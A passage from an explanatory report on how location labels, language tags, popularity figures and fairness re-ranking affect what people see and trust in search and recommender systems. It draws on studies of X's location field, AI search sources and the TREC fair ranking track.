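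Within days, people found that many accounts posting about American politics were apparently outside the United States. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) lists several, including @American, which X placed in Pakistan, and an Ivanka Trump fan account with nearly a million followers, which X placed in Nigeria. X later suspended both. Right-wing accounts got most of the attention, but The Cipher Brief also found an anti-Trump account that gave its location as Charlotte, North Carolina, but connected through the Nigerian app store.

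The most likely motive is money. X pays popular accounts a share of its revenue, and researchers quoted by Michigan Public say that posing as an American pays better than posing as an Indian or a Russian. Fortune (2025) reported no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign governments. But the field did support some existing suspicions. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, had long suspected that Iran ran accounts posing as British people with views on Scottish independence. X showed that one of them had connected through an Iranian version of its Android app.

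The location field was also sometimes wrong. Three NBC journalists found that X placed them in countries they had recently visited. A VPN can make an account appear to be in a country its owner has never visited, and X only warns that the location "may not be accurate". Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* reports that X first showed the country where each account was created, then removed that information because, its head of product, Nikita Bier, said, the data was "not 100% for old accounts". Bier promised accuracy of nearly 99.99% after an update. Even at that rate, about 10,000 of every 100 million accounts would show the wrong location.

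X also didn't define its terms. It listed the account of a person who identifies as a journalist in Gaza as "based in" Poland and "connected via" an app in the United Kingdom. "Connected via" may only mean that the person registered there.

In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied 8,200 accounts that had claimed a US location and mentioned American politics in their profiles. X's location field contradicted the claim for half of these accounts and confirmed it for the other half. The researchers chose this even split, so it doesn't mean that half of such accounts on X are foreign. They collected 1.3 million posts and 3.6 million replies from seven weeks before the field appeared to 14 weeks after it, then compared the change among the contradicted accounts with the change among the confirmed ones.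 This comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a slow news month.

The contradicted accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as the confirmed accounts. The drop was 29.2% for accounts that X placed in Africa, 24.4% for those it placed in Asia, and 1.0% for those it placed in Europe (not statistically significant). Chuai and colleagues think this suggests that the field mainly restrained impostors, since an American who has moved abroad is more likely to be in Europe than in Africa. The contradicted accounts also sent 10.3% fewer replies to people in the US, with no significant change in replies to people elsewhere.

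Readers apparently didn't react to the location field. The average number of reposts and replies per post changed by −1.2% (95% confidence interval −6.7% to +4.6%). The accounts got 14.2% less engagement in total, but only because they posted less. Chuai and colleagues think readers didn't react because X shows the location on the profile page and not beside each post, so people often repost something without seeing it. They couldn't observe who looked at the field. Like the grey text on Twitter, it may have failed to change readers' minds because few saw it.

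The study is observational, so something else that happened in November 2025 could have affected the two groups differently. Suspensions are one possibility. By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 125 of the 4,100 contradicted accounts and 14 of the confirmed ones, but the data doesn't show when. If X suspended some of these accounts because the field drew attention to them, part of the drop reflects X's decisions and not restraint by the people running the accounts. The researchers consider the suspensions too few to change the result much.

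Before the field appeared, the contradicted accounts posted more about cryptocurrency, and more scams and misleading content, than the confirmed accounts. They were also less toxic and didn't lean further left or right. So the field seems to have caught at least as much cross-border fraud as political interference, and a reader who took every foreign location as a sign of propaganda would often be wrong.

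### Prejudice and impersonation

Some critics object that country labels lead people to dismiss sources just because they are foreign, and there is some evidence for this. Moravec and colleagues found that the same label had opposite effects for Russia and Canada, which suggests that people responded to the country as well as to state control. This can be sensible, since Canada's public broadcaster is far more independent than RT. But readers who judge sources by a country's reputation will also distrust honest reporters who live there.

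China provides a larger test because its platforms have to show users' locations. Chuai and colleagues summarise research with mixed results. On Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, showing locations reduced participation across provinces and led to more replies that insulted people for where they came from. In experiments on three Chinese platforms, showing locations reduced cyberbullying because people cared more about the impression they made. These labels mostly distinguish one Chinese province from another, so location tags can feed prejudice even among people of the same nationality.

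People on X quickly used the country field to attack other accounts. The Israeli government complained about "fake 'Gazan' accounts", and X had labelled one of the accounts it referred to as connected through the British app store. That account appears to belong to a man who then filmed himself in front of tents and said he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, for a master's degree in London. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, worried that the data would become "a convenient foil to dismiss any account that we disagree with". Some people also forged evidence. According to Axios, the Department of Homeland Security had to deny a false claim that its account operated from Israel.

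Human Rights Watch, in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), also objected on safety grounds. Journalists and activists who have fled their countries may depend on anonymity because their governments sometimes pursue them abroad. Users can show a region instead of a country, but they appeared to have no way to hide their location completely. Human Rights Watch wants X to either let people opt out or switch the field off.

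Defenders of location labels reply that they reveal impersonation, and the evidence from X supports this. Accounts that claimed to be American posted less after X's label contradicted them, especially where the mismatch was least likely to have an innocent explanation. It's hard to see how readers could have learned where @American was based without the label.

But the reply only applies to accounts that claim to be somewhere they aren't. A Kenyan newspaper that calls itself Kenyan isn't impersonating anyone, so tagging it "Kenya" in search results can't expose a deception. The tag may help a reader who wants local reporting on Kenya, and it may put off one who distrusts African news. To detect impostors, a platform would only need to label accounts whose claimed and inferred locations conflict.

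Even a flag like that would need care, because it can raise false alarms. X lists Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands separately from the United States, so 41 accounts in Chuai and colleagues' sample counted as contradicted although their owners were in US territory. Travel and VPNs also cause false alarms. Chuai and colleagues recommend treating a conflict as one sign of risk among others, telling users how uncertain the location is, and letting people contest it.

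People who want to know whether a ranking favours Western sources, as participants in Glasgow did, need totals rather than a tag on each result. A search page could show a line such as "8 of these 10 articles rely mainly on European sources", which would also give readers less opportunity to mark down individual articles because of where they come from. None of the label experiments tested such a summary, so it is unknown whether people would notice or understand it.

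### What a language tag, filter or edition count tells a user

A language tag helps people judge whether they can read a page, but it's a poor guide to where the page comes from. RT, China Daily and the Tehran Times, three of the 12 accounts that Sadeghi and colleagues studied, all post in English. Someone who took "English" to mean "British or American" would misjudge the origin of all three.

A language filter that acts only on the candidate set is limited in the same way as a filter for African articles, but more severely, because an English query shares words almost only with English pages. Unless the user translated the query, a Swahili filter would leave BM25's list nearly empty, even if the collection held many relevant Swahili articles.

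Multilingual neural retrievers can get around this by turning texts in different languages into lists of numbers, so that a query can be close to a page that shares no words with it. However, such a model may place English pages closer to the query than equally good pages in other languages, because it has usually been trained on far more English. Researchers can test for this by putting translations of the same article into one collection and checking which version the model ranks first. A language filter alone wouldn't reveal this preference to users, because they would see only one language at a time.

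Wikipedia's edition count, which the Glasgow page approximated with a list of available languages, shows how many language communities have written about a topic, but not whether the editions agree or rely on the same sources. An article in 60 languages may be about something people everywhere care about, or just something famous. Sorting by this number in the usual order, highest first, would hide the low counts that anyone looking for neglected topics would want.

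None of the label experiments varied a language tag, and the Glasgow workshops couldn't isolate the effect of their language field. So we can't tell from this evidence whether a language label changes how much people trust a result, or whether people with a language filter read more widely.

There is better evidence on how much a query's language changes the sources. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 real English search queries into Chinese and ran both versions on Google and on Baidu, China's largest search engine, in June and July 2026. They recorded which websites each AI-written answer listed as sources. Google produced an AI answer for 97.6% of the Chinese queries and 97.0% of the English ones. Baidu produced one for 82.0% of the Chinese queries but only 4.0% of the English ones, so the researchers left its English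 answers out of the source comparison.

| | Baidu, Chinese | Google, Chinese | Google, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with sources | 410 | 487 | 484 |
| Average sources per answer | 15.0 | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| Different websites in total | 443 | 2,843 | 2,677 |
| Share of the most-listed website | 27.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.462 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every website appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few websites account for nearly all appearances. Baidu lists almost as many sources per answer as Google, but it draws them from a much smaller pool, and the most common are Baidu's own services, such as its encyclopedia. A user who counted 15 sources under an answer might assume they were varied.

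The 27.1% in the row for the most-listed website presumably includes repeated listings within one answer. Li and colleagues write that they counted each website at most once per answer, but then no website could appear more than 410 times among Baidu's 6,154 listings, or 6.7%. The number of different websites doesn't depend on how repeats are counted, and it supports the same conclusion.

Google's Chinese and English answers had few sources in common. Of the 5,341 websites in the two sets, only 179 (3.4%) appeared in both. Baidu's Chinese answers and Google's English ones shared 25 of 3,095 websites. Yet the answers themselves were often similar. Li and colleagues used a language model to convert each text into a vector, then compared the vectors on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The median similarity between Google's Chinese and English answers was 0.79. The model processed only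 about the first 128 tokens (short pieces of words) of each answer, so the score doesn't reflect later differences.

The 3.4% figure somewhat exaggerates the gap. The researchers counted each web address prefix as a separate website, so the Chinese and English editions of Wikipedia count as two unrelated sources. They also had no baseline, such as the overlap between two runs of the same queries in the same language, and many websites probably appeared only once. They ran all the searches from Milan, where Baidu's results may differ from those people see in China, and the queries were originally questions from English speakers. A Chinese user asking about Chinese schools or hospitals might get a different mix.

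Li and colleagues recorded websites but not the language of the pages, so their study can't settle whether AI search favours English sources. One of Google's most frequent sources for Chinese queries was the website of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that also publishes in Chinese. A language tag on such a result might read "Chinese", and only a country tag would show that the medical advice came from the United States.

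### Which countries and languages researchers audit

Most users can't run 500 queries in two languages, so they depend on researchers to find patterns like these. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 published audits of online platforms. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The US featured in 100 audits, followed by Germany with 24 and the UK with 10. English was a focus of 132, or 75.4% of those where language was relevant, followed by German with 15. Five covered Chinese, and none covered Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. Search was the most common subject, with 78 audits, but 67 audits covered Google and only 4 covered Baidu.

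Urman and colleagues searched for papers in English, in a database that favours some regions, so they could have missed work published elsewhere. They also checked six other languages, including Mandarin, and found no empirical audits in any of them. The skew matters because audit findings from one country may not apply in another. Even if a search engine uses the same ranking model everywhere, it has different pages to choose from in each language, so Google's English results could be balanced while its Hindi results are not.

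The experiments on state-media labels have a similar limit. Nassetta and Gross recruited only Americans, as did Betzer and colleagues, and the outlets they asked about were presented as Russian, Chinese or Serbian. People seem to judge a label partly by what they think of the country on it, so the results could be quite different in India or Nigeria, where "United States" would be a foreign label.

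## Do popularity figures help people question a ranking?

Popularity figures, such as the page views on the Glasgow search page, could help people audit a ranking. Someone who sees that all ten results are among Wikipedia's most-viewed articles can ask whether the ranking favours what is already well known. But people tend to follow a crowd, so showing the figures may also send even more readers to those articles.

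Researchers have studied the crowd-following much more than the auditing.

### What download counts did to unknown songs

The classic experiment is Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers. Visitors chose songs to play, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it.

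The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitor, so differences in a song's success between worlds came from chance and the way people reacted to the early counts.

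The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first version showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second showed them in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top for people in the social influence condition. The researchers measured inequality in downloads with the Gini coefficient. They measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. For example, a song with 8% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another differs by six percentage points for that pair.

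In both versions of the experiment, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and a song's success varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second version. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent condition as a measure of its quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

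A download count partly reflects which song got ahead early, and a visitor who saw only one world could not tell a lucky song from one that most people would have liked anyway.

The second version can't show how much the counts contributed, because the popular songs also had the best positions. The first version put the songs in random order, so it shows that counts alone can make outcomes more unequal, at least among songs nobody knows.

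False popularity figures can also influence what people choose. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts made the least downloaded songs appear to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall. A reader who uses popularity figures to check a ranking therefore has to trust whoever publishes them.

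### Weaker effects in newer experiments

Music Lab showed visitors little more than a band name and a popularity figure. Recent experiments have mostly given people more information, and the popularity figures have had less effect.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. Each person looked at three sets of ten posts and picked up to three from each set to read. The researchers rotated the posts, so the same post appeared at the top for some people and near the bottom for others. They also hid the upvote and comment counts from some people.

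Posts in the lower half of the list had about 40% lower odds of selection than the same posts at the top. Showing upvote counts raised the odds by an estimated 14%, but the 95% interval ran from −23% to +63%, so the experiment can't distinguish a moderate increase from no effect. Neither the counts nor the position changed how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the posts were. When asked how they had chosen, 5.3% mentioned upvotes and 4.6% mentioned position. The low figure for upvotes may be accurate, but position affected choices more than people reported.

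Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each, with either no engagement counts or invented low, medium or high counts of likes, shares and comments. The counts made no significant difference to how accurate people thought a headline was (p = 0.19) or how willing they were to share it (p = 0.07). Accuracy verdicts from ChatGPT, which some participants saw beside the headlines, strongly changed both ratings. Hoq and colleagues warn that engagement counts may look arbitrary outside a familiar platform, because people don't know what number is normal.

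HKUST (2025), the university of one of the researchers, describes a field experiment on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, in which users randomly saw an advert with no likes, one like, or all the likes it had collected. The data covered more than 5.5 million views of 82 adverts. The first like raised the rates of both liking and clicking by almost one percentage point. Further likes led more people to like the advert, but led more people to click on it only when the brand was little known.

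Huang and Lin (2026), in *Social Influence in Social Advertising*, explain this by the difference between public and private acts. Friends can see a like, so people add one partly to fit in. Nobody sees a click, so people click only if they think the product is worth a look, and they discount likes that others may have given out of politeness. *The Effect of Popularity Cues and Peer Endorsements* similarly reports that the total number of likes had no effect on clicks in field tests of Facebook adverts for a mobile app. Adverts that friends had liked got fewer clicks than adverts without such endorsements.

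These results suggest that counts matter most when people know little else about an item, as with an unfamiliar brand or band. One experiment fits this less well. In *Status drives how we cite*, Lakhani and colleagues (2020) surveyed 9,380 academic authors about works they had cited, and randomly revealed or hid each work's citation count. Seeing a low count lowered respondents' opinion of a work's quality, even though they had chosen to cite it and so presumably knew more about it than a Reddit user knows about a trending post. Citation counts may have influenced them anyway because they carry more prestige than likes.

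Social cues have a small average effect on perceived credibility in published experiments. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman, 2026) combined 18 studies with 14,188 participants. Social cues raised perceived credibility by 0.185 standard deviations, and source cues, such as an expert or official author, raised it by 0.406. The average person who saw a social cue gave a higher credibility rating than about 57% of those who didn't. The social cues also included things like how recently a post had been updated, so 0.185 isn't a clean estimate for like counts. Effects were smaller in more recent studies, possibly because people have grown used to such numbers or because better experiments have replaced weaker ones.

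The label on a popularity figure changes how people interpret it. *Most Read Versus Most Shared* (Dagogo-Jack and Watson, 2026) reports nine lab and field studies of the popularity lists that news sites publish. Readers thought "most read" articles were more informative and "most shared" articles more entertaining. Matching the label to what readers were looking for could raise clicks by over 20%. In the University of Georgia's *Labels are everything*, Dagogo-Jack says vaguer labels such as "trending" or "most popular" may just confuse people. Vague labels are also a problem for auditing, because readers can't tell whether a list favours popular items without knowing what its publisher counted.

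### Can people see that a list favours the popular?

These experiments measured whether a popularity figure changed people's opinion of an item or whether they chose it, but none asked people to judge the ranking. The Glasgow workshops did give people page views for auditing, but couldn't isolate the effect of the page views.

A raw count is hard to use as evidence in an audit because the ranking helped to produce it. Suppose the top article on a results page gets 1,000 clicks and the fifth gets 600. The attention curve that the TREC organisers used gives the fifth position a weight of 0.43, compared with 1.00 for the first. Dividing clicks by weight gives about 1,400 for the fifth article, so it did better than the top article once we account for how few people would have looked at it. A reader who sees only the raw counts would conclude that the ranking had got the order right.

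Monthly page views, which the TREC data used, are a little better because they include visits from everywhere, not just from the list in question. They still reflect which pages search engines sent people to. Like the Glasgow country tags, they also need a baseline, since nearly every article on some topics is well known.

Research on recommenders suggests that people may notice popularity bias without seeing any figures. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a study in which Lesota and colleagues asked participants to assess the popularity bias of recommendation lists. People generally perceived differences between algorithms when the researchers defined the bias as miscalibration, a mismatch between how popular the recommended items are and how popular the user's usual choices are. For example, if one-fifth of the songs someone listens to are chart hits,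 a list in which four-fifths are hits would be miscalibrated. An earlier study of perceived popularity bias reached a different conclusion. Perhaps people can compare a list with their own taste more easily than with a whole catalogue they have never seen.

Explanations seem to help. In a 500-person study, Alves, Jannach and Ferrari (2024) gave some groups film recommendations with more low-budget films and fewer blockbusters. People in these groups chose more of the less prominent films and didn't think the system was any worse, but they thought it was fairer only when it explained what it was doing. Without an explanation, they didn't notice what the researchers had changed, and people presumably wouldn't notice a list that quietly favours blockbusters either.

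People may not mind seeing fewer popular items much. Ungruh, Volk and colleagues (2024) had 40 people test music recommenders that reduce popularity bias and found no drop in satisfaction, though a study that small could easily miss a modest one.

### Letting people set the popularity of their list

A system can let people change how much popularity counts, instead of showing them a popularity figure. In *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, Harper, Xu and colleagues (2015) built such a control for MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. Users pressed a button for "more popular" or "less popular", and the list changed immediately. MovieLens has also let people switch between ranking models.

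Behind the buttons was a simple weighted average:

score = (1 − w) × prediction + w × popularity

The prediction estimates how much this user will like the film, and w is the popularity weight that the buttons change. Both inputs are percentiles, so a prediction of 0.95 puts the film above 95% of the others for this user. Popularity has no influence if w is zero, and a negative w favours obscure films.

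Suppose Film A is a near-perfect match that few people have seen, with a prediction of 0.95 and a popularity of 0.10. Film B is a good match and a hit, with a prediction of 0.85 and a popularity of 0.90.

| Popularity weight (w) | Film A | Film B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.850 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.908 | 0.853 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.865 | 0.855 | A |
| 0.12 | 0.848 | 0.856 | B |
| 0.20 | 0.780 | 0.860 | B |

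They swap places when w passes about 0.11. In general, the swap happens when w equals the gap in prediction divided by the sum of the two gaps, which here is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80).

Harper and colleagues invited 2,023 users to try the control. Of these, 168 tuned their list and 148 answered a survey. About 85% moved away from the default setting. Most wanted more popular films, though a minority wanted more obscure ones. Harper thinks this shows that MovieLens was recommending films that were too obscure on average. People said their adjusted list fitted their preferences better than the original, was more helpful for finding something to watch, and had a more appropriate level of popularity.

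Only 8% of the people invited tuned a list, and they were probably the ones who cared most about their recommendations. People may also prefer a list because they have just spent time adjusting it. But they adjusted their lists in different directions, so they weren't only pressing whichever button seemed to be the right answer, and no single default would have suited all of them.

The researchers also simulated how the control would affect the range of films recommended. The system recommended about 14,500 distinct films across all users with no popularity weight, and about 6,800 with a weight of just 5%.

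A 5% weight could remove more than half the films, even though it didn't swap films A and B, probably because recommendation lists come from the very top of the predictions, where the percentiles are almost equal. If one film has a prediction of 0.999 and a popularity of 0.50, and another has 0.990 and 0.90, they swap places at a weight of about 0.02 because their predictions differ by only 0.009. A small weight has little effect on the order of films that differ a lot in predicted appeal, but it reorders the few dozen films that are close to making the first page.

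A popularity control can please nearly everyone who uses it and still narrow the range of films that users see overall. Each person who presses "more popular" gets a list they like better, with as many films as before. Nothing on their screen shows that thousands of other films have disappeared from everybody's lists. This harms the people who made those films and the viewers who would have liked them.

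The narrowing could reinforce itself over time. A film that the system doesn't recommend gets fewer ratings, so it stays unpopular and the system has less data for predicting who would like it. Music Lab showed a similar process with songs, although visitors there were reacting to counts and had no setting to change.

The simulation may overstate the loss. Real users wouldn't all choose the same weight, and those who asked for obscure films would bring some of them back. The number of distinct films is also a crude measure, since a film recommended to one person counts as much as one recommended to a million. The share of exposure going to the most popular films would be more informative. But most people in the experiment did move towards popular films, so the simulation is probably right that there would be a loss.

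The narrowing isn't necessarily a reason to remove the control. If MovieLens had been recommending films that most people found too obscure, some of those 14,500 films were on lists where nobody wanted them. Whether 6,800 is too few depends on what the site is for, and users can't settle that by each adjusting their own control. It might reasonably be too few for a public library but enough for a site meant only to help people choose something for tonight.

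### Sliders for art

In *ArtEx*, Yilma, Hendrawan and colleagues (2025) tested popularity and diversity sliders in a recommender for paintings. They asked 151 people to collect ten prints they liked from 21,384 paintings. They randomly assigned 39 people to have no sliders, 52 to have one popularity slider and one diversity slider, and 60 to have a popularity slider and five diversity sliders, including one each for genre, country, technique and period.

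The popularity slider sets β, and the system adds β times a painting's popularity score to its personal score. Apart from how the scores are scaled, this is the MovieLens formula, and it gives the same order when w = β / (1 + β). A β of 0.125 therefore corresponds to the weight of 0.11 at which films A and B swap. The diversity slider scores the whole set of paintings by adding the square roots of the number from each genre, so two landscapes, a portrait and a still life score more (1.41 + 1 + 1) than four landscapes (2).

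The sliders made no significant difference to how many paintings people looked up, rated or collected, or how many pages they went through. On average, people with two sliders moved the popularity slider 2.4 times, and people with six moved it about once.

Yilma and colleagues then compared people who had sliders according to how much they used them.

| Group | People | Average number of paintings rated | Share of ratings with five stars |
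|---|---|---|---|
| No sliders available | 39 | 64 | not reported |
| Sliders moved at most once | 34 | 97 | 20.6% |
| Sliders moved 2 to 5 times | 42 | 64 | 27.0% |
| Sliders moved more than 5 times | 36 | 51 | 31.7% |

They conclude that active slider users worked more efficiently, because they reached ten good paintings while rating fewer mediocre ones. But people chose how much to use the sliders, and the top two rows suggest that this matters. People who had sliders but ignored them rated about 50% more paintings than people who had none, though the two groups should behave much alike. That looks like a difference between the people themselves, which could also explain the rest of the pattern.

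The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were and how much control they felt they had, but the published results don't include the answers. The researchers also don't report whether people with a popularity slider ended up with more famous paintings, or whether different people's collections became more alike. So the study can't show whether the narrowing in the MovieLens simulation also happens with paintings.

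A longer trial, which tested a diversity setting rather than a popularity one, found that people use such controls. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), participants in a 53-day deployment could switch between standard recommendations and a more diverse ranking. They made 248 settings changes and rated their satisfaction 3.93 out of 5 on average. They clicked on 65.4% of the standard recommendations and 62.1% of the diverse ones. The paper concludes that diversity works best as an option that users choose. But clicks on individual lists can't show whether the range of items across all users grew or shrank.

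Only 8% of invited MovieLens users tuned a list, which suggests that most people won't use a slider. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Stein and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the system automatically match the popularity of recommendations to each user's taste, which would reach people who never open a settings page. However, a slider tells users that popularity affects their list and lets them see what happens when they change it. With automatic adjustment, someone who suspects that the system is steering them towards hits has no setting to inspect, and can't easily tell whether the hits reflect their own taste or the system's mistaken guess about it.

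## Can filters and re-ranking fix a skewed list?

Suppose a student searches Wikipedia for "famous surgeon" because she wants to read about African surgeons, and the collection holds 60 relevant articles about them. BM25 fetches 100 candidates, four of which are about Africans, and MonoT5 re-ranks all 100. The student then ticks "Africa" in the filter menu. Her results depend on when the system applies the filter.

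### Filtering after and before retrieval

A filter that acts after retrieval works like this:

1. BM25 scores the whole collection and keeps the best 100 articles.
2. MonoT5 reorders those 100.
3. The filter removes the 96 articles without the tag "Africa".

The student sees four articles. The other 56 never reached MonoT5, and only a different query could bring them back.

A filter that acts before retrieval changes the order of the steps:

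1. The system sets aside every article without the tag "Africa".
2. BM25 scores what is left and keeps the best 100.
3. MonoT5 reorders those 100.

Now all 60 relevant articles can appear, as long as each shares a word with the query. BM25 fills the other 40 places with African articles that merely contain "famous" or "surgeon", and MonoT5 should move most of them down.

MonoT5 processes 100 articles either way, so the compute-intensive step takes no longer. A system that can't filter first could fetch a longer candidate list and filter that. But if African articles continued to appear at a rate of four per hundred, it would need about 1,500 candidates to collect all 60, and MonoT5 would have to process 15 times as many articles.

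The student can't tell from the screen which filter she used. Participants in Glasgow felt that filters came too late, which is literally true when filtering happens after retrieval. A line such as "Africa: 4 of the 100 articles fetched" would at least show her where the shortage arose.

Neither filter balances a list. Filtering first replaces a mostly European page with an entirely African one. Someone who wants a mixture needs the system to reorder the results, and the mix then depends on how many African articles are among the candidates.

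### How the candidate set limits re-ranking

Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis (2024), in *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings*, calculated how much exposure a group can get in a list of 100, depending on how many of its articles are listed and where they rank. They concluded that adding more of a group's articles to the list raises its exposure much more than moving up the ones already there.

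Under their attention weight, 1 / log2(rank + 1), twenty African articles in the last twenty places get more total weight than four in the first four. The weights of all 100 positions add up to about 20.9. The four articles have 2.56 of that, or 12%, and the twenty have 3.07, or 15%.

However, this depends on people reading to the end. If they look only at the first ten results, the top four articles get 56% of the exposure and the bottom twenty get none. The conclusion therefore applies better to long lists, such as the 500-article lists in TREC 2022, than to an ordinary search page. On a short page, an article must be in the candidate set to be seen, but its exposure then depends on its rank.

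Research on recommenders points to the same limit. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022), a first stage that picks too few relevant items from a group can produce an "irrecoverably unfair" candidate set. *From Models to Systems* (2024) proves that, even if every later stage were perfect, retrieval quality would still limit how far a recommender could close a gap between groups. That gap is in how useful the recommendations are, not in exposure.

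The newest test gives more qualified support. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) ran six re-rankers, including MonoT5 and three models that write out their reasoning before scoring a document, on the TREC 2022 data. Each reordered the top 500 articles, and the researchers scored the first ten for relevance and for how evenly exposure was spread, with 1 as the best score on both. With keyword queries, MonoT5 raised relevance from 0.25 to 0.39 and left fairness at 0.338. Across all models and settings, relevance ranged from 0.25 to 1.00, while fairness stayed between 0.33 and 0.35.

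On average, Rank1, one of the reasoning models, did not make the results more international, but a single query could suggest that it did. For "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats", seven of BM25's first ten articles had American subjects, while Rank1 brought in articles about boats from Indonesia, Palau and Portugal.

Samuel and colleagues note that a re-ranker can't add variety that the 500 candidates lack, but a shortage of candidates can't fully explain their results. In one setting, the pool held so many relevant articles that most models filled the first ten places almost entirely with them, yet fairness didn't change. Developers had trained the models only on relevance, so nothing in that training favored the other relevant articles in the pool. An article's text also often doesn't mention its region. The experiment shows that improving relevance doesn't also bring balance,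 but it didn't include a re-ranker that aims for balance.

### Getting more articles into the candidate set

If too few of a group's articles reach the re-ranker, the obvious remedy is to fetch more. Jänich (2025) tests several ways to do this in a Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Fair Group-Based Exposure of Documents in Ranked Search Results*.

One method starts from a map that links every article to the articles most like it. When the re-ranker scores a candidate highly, the system adds the linked articles to the pool, which can bring in articles that keyword search missed. Jänich changed the links to favour other groups, for instance by connecting each article only to similar articles from different regions. A good result about a French surgeon could then lead to a similar biography from Kenya. Another method has a language model write extra search terms or new queries aimed at groups with few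 results.

Jänich reports that these methods brought groups closer to equal shares of exposure without making the results less relevant. They also spare users from needing to know which words to add to a query. Equal exposure is only one of several possible goals, however.

### What a fairness button does

The "auto-fairness" function on the Glasgow page re-ranks a list towards a target share for each group. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes a method of this kind that LinkedIn's recruiter search used. In that method, for every k, the first k results should include at least p × k members of each group, rounded down, where p is the group's target share.

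The simplest way to follow this rule is to fill the list one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the system adds that group's highest-ranked remaining article. Otherwise, it adds the highest-ranked remaining article overall.

With a 20% target for Africa, the list needs one African article in the first five, two in the first ten and four in the first twenty. At position 25 it needs a fifth, but the student's candidate set has only four, so the system must give the place to another group or break the rule. Four articles make a very thin filtered page, but they are enough to balance the first two pages of a mixed list. They may not be the best four of the 60, though, because BM25 chose them by counting words.

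The rule assumes that each person or article belongs to exactly one group. A Wikipedia article can belong to several regions, so a system would have to decide, for example, whether an article about a Nigerian surgeon who worked in London counts for Africa, for Europe or half for each.

### How the target changes the result

The choice of target affects the page more than the method does. The organisers of the TREC track needed a target to score competing systems, and Ekstrand and colleagues explain why the obvious choices were unsatisfactory. If the target were Wikipedia's own mix, a system could get full marks by reproducing Wikipedia's biases. Giving every group the same share would not reflect differences in how many relevant articles each group has. The organisers had no good data on what the mix would be without those biases, so they compromised. For regions, the target is the average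 of the group's share of the relevant articles and its share of world population. For gender, they used an equal share in place of the population share.

Their score, attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), compares this target with the exposure that a list actually gives each group:

exposure share = sum of the weights of the group's articles / sum of the weights of all groups' articles

AWRF = 1 − JS(exposure shares, target shares)

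JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are. It is the sum over all groups of ½ × p × log2(p / m) + ½ × q × log2(q / m), where p is a group's exposure share, q is its target share and m is the midpoint between them. JS is 0 when the two sets match and 1 when they have no group in common, so a list whose exposure shares match the targets has an AWRF of 1.

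In the five-article list from the first section, Europe had 70% of the exposure, Asia 18% and Africa 12%. Suppose these are the only regions, with about 10%, 70% and 20% of the population respectively, and that 60% of the relevant articles are European, 25% Asian and 15% African.

| Target | Europe | Asia | Africa | Minimum places in the first ten (Europe, Asia, Africa) | AWRF of the five-article list |
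|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of the relevant articles | 60% | 25% | 15% | 6, 2, 1 | 0.99 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3, 3, 3 | 0.90 |
| TREC's compromise | 35% | 47.5% | 17.5% | 3, 4, 1 | 0.90 |
| World population | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1, 7, 2 | 0.69 |

The same list is almost perfectly fair by one standard and far from fair by another. A button that applied the first target would barely change the list, while one that applied the last would fill most of the page with Asian articles. Equal shares and TREC's compromise give the list the same score but would produce different pages.

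The formula can vary too. Jänich takes the square root of the divergence, which would lower the 0.69 in the last row to 0.44. A fairness score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the target.

The right target also depends on who is searching. The TREC task was to help Wikipedia's volunteer editors find articles that need work, and a population-based target suits people who want to fill gaps in an encyclopedia. A reader looking for the most famous surgeons may reasonably prefer the mix found in the relevant articles, or may not care about the mix.

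### What the TREC teams achieved

In 2022 five teams submitted 27 sets of rankings, called runs, for the main task, which asked for one list of 500 articles per query. The organisers multiplied AWRF by relevance (nDCG) so a team couldn't win with a balanced list of irrelevant articles.

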